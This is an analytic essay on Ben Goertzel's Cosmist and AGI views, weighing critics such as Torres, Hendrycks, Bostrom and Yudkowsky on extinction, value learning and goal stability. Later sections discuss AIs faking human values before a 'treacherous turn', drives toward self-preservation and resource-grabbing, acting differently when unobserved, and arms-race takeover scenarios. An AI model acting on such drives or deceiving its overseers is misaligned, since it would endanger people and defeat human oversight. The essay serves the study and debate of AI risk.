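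Goertzel welcomes the copies. He imagines placing one mind in many different bodies, so that a single stream of awareness divides into several. Torres's argument shows that two copies cannot both be strictly identical to the original person, but Goertzel could give up strict identity and keep continuity, since each copy would remember the same life and carry on from it. Torres's other doubt, whether an upload would be conscious, is more serious. If uploads felt nothing, a world that uploaded everyone would contain no joy, however smooth the transition was.

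### The charge of pro-extinctionism

In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Torres tells Midlane that Goertzel introduced and championed modern Cosmism. Torres describes it as transhumanism plus the ambition to re-engineer the whole universe, and counts it as the C in "TESCREAL", which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru introduced the label in a paper on how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents the paper.

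The TESCREAL label groups Goertzel with Yudkowsky, whose rationalist community is the R in the acronym. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the people it covers share premises, for example that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange, but complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these views as holding all the rest. This complaint applies to Goertzel up to a point. Longtermists often count the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and critics should not attribute that reasoning to him merely because he is a Cosmist. But the complaint does not answer objections to what Goertzel himself wrote, and Brennan's description of cosmism as "a near-synonym to extropianism" is too brief to help with those.

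Torres's more careful work allows a more exact charge. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct is bad if it involves suffering or early death. Three kinds of view differ about the rest:

- **Equivalence views** locate all the badness in Going Extinct. If everyone freely chose not to have children and the species faded away, nothing bad would have happened.
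- **Further-loss views** hold that Being Extinct is bad as well, because it ends such things as art, science and the happiness of future people.
- **Pro-extinctionist views** hold that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most people who hold them still oppose killing anyone.

Torres does not place Goertzel in this scheme, and where Goertzel fits depends on what "humanity" includes. If it includes any intelligent or morally comparable descendants, as some writers hold, Goertzel has a further-loss view, because a universe without minds would lack the joy and choice he values. If "humanity" means only *Homo sapiens*, and other joyful minds exist, he comes close to an equivalence view. Forcibly abolishing humanity would be wrong, but a transformation that everyone chose would be no tragedy, even if it left no *Homo sapiens*.

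Goertzel is not a pro-extinctionist on the strict definition, since he never argues that the absence of humans is itself an improvement. Elsewhere, Torres uses the word more loosely, for views that aim to replace our species with successors. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors, and accuses "digital eugenicists" of caring only about final extinction. Goertzel would accept terminal extinction if everybody chose to transform. But he would also let people refuse, so his plan does not aim to replace them.

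Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and so should find little wrong with a voluntary transformation in which nobody suffers or dies early. Torres would then have to object that the change would not really be voluntary, that uploading kills people, or that something precious would end with our species. Torres has some sympathy with the last objection, and told Midlane, "I like the way things are. I want to preserve this." Goertzel called this value "Nostalgia" and ranked it low.

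Goertzel is also not alone in his answer to the hypothetical choice. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to create superintelligences that care about one another and have fun. If being willing to make that trade defines pro-extinctionism, the term covers Yudkowsky as well as Goertzel, even though Yudkowsky greatly fears the AI that Goertzel wants to build.

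### The argument against happy machines

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks objects to risking humanity for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs. He mentions neither Goertzel nor Cosmism, and argues mainly against total utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise total pleasure minus suffering across all sentient beings. The theory gives humans no special weight. If AIs could feel far more pleasure than people from the same resources, and could exist in far greater numbers, the theory would imply that people should give them everything.

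Hendrycks considers a compromise that the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe, in which such AIs receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans keep 0.01 per cent. He replies that so small a share shows where utilitarian priorities lie, and that nobody can control events precisely enough to guarantee it. He also imagines a public vote to limit the power of AIs. Utilitarians who thought the limits would prevent too much future happiness might release the AIs anyway and accept some risk of extinction.

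Goertzel is not a total utilitarian, since he values growth and choice as well as joy, but the vote is still an awkward case for him. The voters would be exercising choice while restricting the growth and choice of the AIs, which the *Manifesto* would not allow legacy humans to do. His position also resembles the view, which the AI Frontiers essay attributes to the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that human extinction would be acceptable if people really were holding the universe back. Goertzel accepts much the same claim but doubts that people ever will hold the universe back.

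Hendrycks recommends replacing utilitarianism with "Eigenism", the view that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. Under this view, parents may put their own children before strangers, and humanity may show AIs consideration without letting AIs replace it. Eigenism would count against Goertzel's choice of a joyful world of strangers. It would count less against his gradual ascent, because people are far more closely connected to their own future selves and children, even upgraded ones, than to an AI from a laboratory.

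### Whether choice protects those who refuse

Goertzel's best defence is that legacy humans and transhuman minds could live side by side. Ćirković supports this with the history of life. Complex cells did not wipe out bacteria, which found new niches, and birds diversified alongside mammals. He therefore rejects the accusation that transhumanists have "given up" on mankind. But his examples concern very large groups of organisms, and humanity is a single species. Bacteria as a whole have done well, but most species that ever lived are extinct. The examples show that new forms of life need not eliminate old ones, but they do not show that any particular species will survive.

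The number of refusers matters too. Goertzel treats them as a minority whose wishes the rest should respect. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, says that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want superintelligence or digital posthumans to take over, and that the vast majority do not want to become uploaded minds. "Approximately all" is an exaggeration, and people have often come to want technologies they once found repellent. But if Torres is roughly right, the rule against holding others back would restrict most of humanity for the benefit of a few enthusiasts and their machines.

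A human majority might not last either. Goertzel expects that uploaded minds can be copied, and if every mind's choices counted equally, 8.3 billion people would be only 0.01 per cent of a population of 83 trillion. His earlier principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth would not help them, because it settled such conflicts by overall happiness and growth. The resources of a farm that feeds a village could instead be used to run a great many happy programs. The village would keep its farm only as long as the stronger minds gave its refusal enough weight, and the villagers could not check the calculation.

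Goertzel offers the reassurance that humans will be too weak to disturb the future. That weakness would give transhuman minds little reason to fear legacy humans and remove them, but it would also leave legacy humans with no means of resisting if those minds wanted their land or energy.

Stronger minds could also shape people's decisions while respecting every one of them. Goertzel says that people living with a global brain would make free choices, but that it would influence and condition everything they did. The brain-computer interface he describes can change whom its user loves. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, and the species dies out over 120 years. Each person would have chosen freely if it persuaded them by honest argument, but the outcome would look the same from outside if it exploited their weaknesses, and people might be unable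 to tell the difference.

Even perfect respect for each person's right to remain human would not ensure that humanity survived, because a species also needs enough members to sustain itself. Torres notes that estimates of the minimum population range from 150 to 40,000 people. If most children in each generation of legacy humans joined the global brain, humanity could die out even though everyone's wishes were respected.

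Goertzel could give refusers firmer protection by treating their choice as a limit that no amount of joy or growth may override. They would then keep their bodies, their homes and enough resources to live on, whatever the stronger minds calculated. But he would have to abandon the idea that all three values can be weighed against one another, and the protection would last only if minds far beyond ours kept this one commitment to human beings however much their other values changed.

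## Whether AI left free to grow would wipe people out

Goertzel's third claim is a forecast, so whether it is true does not depend on his values. In his 2015 review, Goertzel sums up the opposing case, which he attributes to both Yudkowsky and Bostrom, in six steps:

1. Known physics very likely permits superintelligence.
2. A very likely route to it is a machine that improves itself.
3. People will usually find it very hard to predict where such a machine's development leads.
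4. If people build a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals and let it modify itself freely, it will probably stop pursuing those goals.
5. A self-modifying superintelligence will most likely end up with goals that have little to do with human values.
6. Humanity would quite likely end as a result, because the superintelligence would have no more reason to care about people than builders have to care about the ants under a construction site.

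Goertzel tends to agree with steps 1 to 4, partly accepts step 5 and largely rejects step 6. Because he accepts step 4, he can't use the simplest argument for optimism, that an AI will stay kind because its makers gave it kind goals. He needs another reason to expect that its later goals will leave room for people, or that an indifferent AI will leave them alone. On the second point, he suggests only that very advanced AGIs might go somewhere humans cannot detect. He adds that people can't judge the odds of this any better than ants can predict whether settlers on a new continent will destroy their colonies. That is a reason to be unsure about step 6, but not to think it unlikely.

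Even if the last step is doubtful, the risk can still be large. Suppose, for illustration, that step 4 has a 90 per cent chance of being true, step 5 a 50 per cent chance if step 4 is true, and step 6 a 20 per cent chance if both are. The chance of extinction by this route is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9 per cent. Someone with these figures would be right to reject the claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, but would still have good reason to be frightened. Goertzel offers no figures of his own. In the 2026 podcast debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Liron Shapira asked him for the probability of doom, and he answered "π percent" because he sees no rational way to estimate it.

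### The "Scary Idea" and random minds

Goertzel had made much the same case in a 2010 essay against what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race. He could find no clear argument for it in print, so he put one together from conversations and online posts. According to this argument, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are also fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them. An AGI might also improve itself explosively, in a "hard takeoff" that nobody could stop, and unless it started from a provably friendly design, it would probably not respect people's right to exist.

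Goertzel finds the claim about random minds fairly plausible but rejects most of the rest. He thinks human values are robust because they have already survived a great deal of change. He considers a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before some system has obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He also doubts, as he later does with Pitt, that anyone could prove an AGI safe, and adds that a proof based on today's physics might fail when scientists next revise that physics.

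His central reply is that nobody plans to build a random mind. He repeats it in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute. Goertzel recalls that Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer in his class at Rutgers University, told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, her argument was about random minds. He answered that he wanted to build a mind with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care and bring it into society. She then argued only that the risk was above zero and the stakes were high. Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea, at least not to his satisfaction.

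Goertzel's reply defeats the argument from random minds, but a mind can be far from random and still be dangerous. Whether an AI turns out safe depends on its makers' skill and on how much it changes after they build it, and each round of self-modification makes a safe outcome harder to secure. Goertzel himself expects an AGI's experiences to lead it in directions very different from anything people now foresee, so its initial design offers less reassurance as it changes. The makers may also choose the wrong goals. In a later essay, he names maximising a company's profit and a military's success as goals that an AI's architecture might serve.

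Goertzel proposed relying on experiments instead of proof. Researchers would build early AGIs such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world. The plan is sensible if the early systems stay weak for long enough. But in the 2026 debate with Shapira, he said he expected human-level AGI to become significantly superhuman within six months or a year, so most of the study would have to be finished before human-level AGI arrived.

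### Intelligence, goals and self-preservation

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a mind's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on its ultimate goals. Goertzel objects to the words "in principle". Thermodynamics allows, in principle, that your head could spontaneously reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about this. He wants to know which goals very intelligent minds are likely to have in the actual universe. He also doubts that intelligence comes in well-defined levels, since a given kind of mind may be suited to some goals and very bad at pursuing others.

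In their dialogue, Muehlhauser and Goertzel discussed a hypothetical machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called the goal stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by Goertzel's own goals, and that the machine would have no reason to give it up. Goertzel then roughly defined a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it interacted freely with the world and could revise its goals from experience. He suspected that no real mind could be wholly devoted to such a goal, because pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation. Real minds would also rely on less deliberate processes that need less computation, and these might lead them away from the goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this.

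Goertzel later used a comparison with animals to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* argues that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and that humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals. This is weak evidence about machines, because mammals also nurse their young, and their compassion may come from parental care rather than from intelligence. Goertzel and Pitt report that de Garis drew the opposite lesson from humans, who exploit less intelligent creatures and seldom change their diet for those creatures' sake.

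Even without predicting what AIs will want, the orthogonality thesis blocks the inference that a sufficiently intelligent AI must be kind, which Goertzel has not established. He told Shapira that the thesis was "very dishonest and misleading", but agreed that its weakest version is probably true, namely that at least one highly intelligent mind with distasteful morals is possible. He also said he had tried and failed to convince himself that an AI that starts out nasty would become compassionate as it grew.

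Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some means are useful for almost any goal. A machine would make more paperclips, or be more likely to cure malaria, if it had more resources and nobody switched it off. *Superintelligence* therefore predicts that a broad range of intelligent agents would try to survive, gather resources and keep their goals intact. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) explains that this worries people because an AI that pursued these aims without limit would eventually come into conflict with humans.

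Goertzel objects that nobody knows whether a "broad" range means 90 per cent of likely minds or 0.01 per cent. He compares the thesis to a dog's assumption that all future super-dogs will care mainly about sex, meat and running around in fields. He thinks drives such as self-preservation suit separate individuals competing for scarce resources, whereas future AIs may merge into a mindplex and have plenty of everything.

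The complaint about numbers is fair, but the comparison with dogs misses part of Bostrom's argument. A dog wants meat because it evolved to. A machine pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no evolutionary history or rivals, because it could not finish the job otherwise. Goertzel's better reply is that advanced minds will not be devoted to a single goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* supports him by arguing that a superintelligence would keep a variety of values because they help intelligence stay balanced and adaptive in an unpredictable world. Such a mind would be less likely to turn everything into paperclips, but its variety of values would not necessarily protect people, since it could still want the land they live on.

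### Whether taught values are real

Goertzel's main positive reason for optimism is the Value Learning Thesis, from the same IEET essay as his Value Evolution Thesis. He thinks a system that grows from below human intelligence to roughly the human level will very likely act on human values once it reaches that level, if two conditions are met. Its teachers must instil some variety of human values consistently and thoroughly, through real interactions as well as in the abstract. The system must also have little computing power beyond what it needs to do what its teachers ask.

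Goertzel argues that, for a mind with few spare resources, holding human values is simpler than faking them. Yudkowsky stresses that human values are complex, which makes a random mind unlikely to have them. Goertzel adds that this complexity also makes them hard to fake. He compares faking them to lying, which requires keeping track of more and more lies, and points to people who immerse themselves in a foreign culture and often end up adopting it sincerely. He also takes mirror neurons to show that the brain reuses the machinery of its own mind to understand other minds. That saves effort, and he thinks it works best when the minds share values. He allows that his argument may hold for some AI designs more than others.

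The thesis is Goertzel's best answer to what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. But an AI might neither hold human values nor fake them. A student can learn a rule that works for every exercise in the textbook but fails on other problems, without intending to deceive the teacher. An AI could likewise learn something that matches human values in every situation its trainers thought of but departs from them in others. This might even be simpler than learning the values themselves.

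The condition about spare resources also stops holding at a bad moment, when the AGI improves itself. Goertzel told Shapira that a human-level AGI should be able to make itself ten to a hundred times as efficient just by rewriting its software. An AGI that became ten times as efficient could do its old work with a tenth of its computing power, leaving the rest spare. By then its values might be real and lasting, as a well-raised adult's often are, but the thesis covers only the period before the improvement.

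Goertzel sees some support for his view in today's large language models, because training can meaningfully influence how they behave. But training would also influence a model that only acted as if it held its trainers' values, so this evidence does not show whether a model actually holds them. His own experiments do not settle the matter either. In 2026 his team was testing OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. It sometimes misunderstood what its user wanted and did the wrong thing, and it occasionally disabled itself with a bad modification, so the team had it test changes on a clone first. These are failures of competence, and the team had not yet given the agent the benevolent goal system that Goertzel planned for it.

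A better test would teach the same values to several systems with different amounts of spare computing power, then put each one in unfamiliar situations where abandoning those values would benefit it and nobody seemed to be watching. If Goertzel is right, the systems with the least spare computing power should keep their values most reliably. In his 2015 review, he already called for experiments on when weaker AIs make treacherous turns.

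### What competition would reward

Goertzel's reply to the claim that AIs will preserve themselves and their goals creates a problem for his optimism. He imagines two competing AGIs. System A may build any successor it can think of, while system B may build only successors that continue its own identity. A can build everything B can and more, so A's most powerful possible successor is at least as powerful as B's. He draws the same conclusion about goals. In a struggle for power, he expects the winners to be systems whose only goal is to create the most powerful successors.

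The same reasoning applies to concern for people. An AI that must leave farmland to farmers has fewer options than one that may cover it with computers. Competition would tend to favour AIs that drop this restriction, unless the restriction was almost no disadvantage or other AIs enforced it. The winners in Goertzel's example would also be dangerous because, even if they did not care about preserving themselves, they would be devoted to increasing power, which is much of what Bostrom feared.

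Goertzel answered in 2015 that he doubted AGIs would compete in this simple way. By 2026 he considered the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous, and he told Shapira that he feared an arms race in which a "Trump AI" and a "Xi Jinping AI" must each modify itself faster than the other. He still expects superintelligences to cooperate, because minds that share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than minds that hide them. But AIs can cooperate with one another without caring about people, and he grants that a mindplex could be malevolent.

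His most technical attempt at a remedy is Goertzel (2024), *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*. A metagoal is a goal about how to manage one's goals. One kind aims to keep an AI's main goals stable, and the other lets them change gradually. The stabilising kind relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be one round of self-revision and d the distance between two states of the system. F is a contraction if, for some number c below 1 and all states x and y,

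d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y)

Each revision then changes the system by at most c times as much as the one before, and the system approaches a fixed point where revision changes nothing. If the first revision moves the system a distance D, all the revisions together move it at most D/(1 − c), which is 2D when c is 0.5 and 100D when c is 0.99. Goertzel applies the theorem to probabilities of states and only sketches his proofs.

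Goertzel suggests that if an AI's survival or growth seems infeasible under either kind of metagoal, it could set both aside and modify itself more adventurously. An AI losing an arms race would be in this position, so the protection might lapse when people needed it most. He told Shapira that he had convinced himself mathematically that a benevolent system could keep its goals once it was intelligent enough to predict the effects of changing itself. But he had no such proof for systems at about human level, which are the ones he worries about.

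In 2015, Goertzel thought a human-friendly AGI would probably drop its original goals. He now thinks a suitably designed one would probably stay benevolent. The two views are compatible if an AGI's goals can change a great deal while it stays kind to people, but a sceptic would doubt that this is possible.

### Whether to slow down

In a post replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel concedes that nobody can rule out human extinction from AGI or guarantee a good outcome. He thinks people can improve the odds by designing AIs to reflect on themselves, having them learn by helping in medicine, education and science, and putting them under the control of many people rather than a few. He fears that mass unemployment will bring terrorism and fascist crackdowns before superintelligence arrives. He also objects that their book treats beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader's comment under the post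 points out that the book makes a narrower claim, about superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques. Goertzel is building a different kind of system because he considers current language models unsuitable.

The argument became more practical when Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) grants that much of what Amodei and others say is reasonable, including that the risks are real and that the field is proceeding without adequate care. But he finds their sincere worry mixed with self-interest and elitism, which he traces to a conflict between selfish and group-minded motives that evolved in everyone, himself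 included. He may be right about the motives, but people can propose a good policy for bad reasons, so his diagnosis does not show that slowing down would not make anyone safer.

Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 that governments could not ban AGI. Officials would struggle to tell it apart from ordinary software, and if some countries broke a ban, those least concerned with ethics would take the lead. Goertzel and Pitt instead proposed nine ways to make a good outcome more likely. They said developers should build AGIs that can acquire ethical knowledge, teach them ethics in a way that suits their stage of development, and give them stable goal systems. The early stages of self-improvement should be fairly slow, with close human involvement. Developers should also link AGIs tightly to the global brain, help people with opposing views reach consensus, and create a supportive community of AGIs.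 Finally, they should advance AGI and the theory of its ethics together at a measured pace, and develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

Goertzel and Pitt also preferred open development, though they admitted that terrorists could copy an open-source AGI. They were somewhat reassured that terrorist groups seldom have the skill to turn published science into working technology. But an AGI that anyone could use would make that skill much easier to get.

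Several of the nine safeguards take time, and Amodei's slowdown would provide some. Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGI soon so that careful developers could finish before others had the infrastructure to rush ahead by brute force. By 2026 Goertzel was complaining that the mainstream industry put profit and national security first. Even so, when Shapira asked whether he would turn an imaginary dial that halved the time to every group's next breakthrough, he said yes, because he expects his own group to reach AGI first either way. But the dial would also halve his group's lead. If his group needed four years and its nearest rival five, the lead would shrink from a year to six months, leaving the group half as long to find out whether its AGI's values were real.
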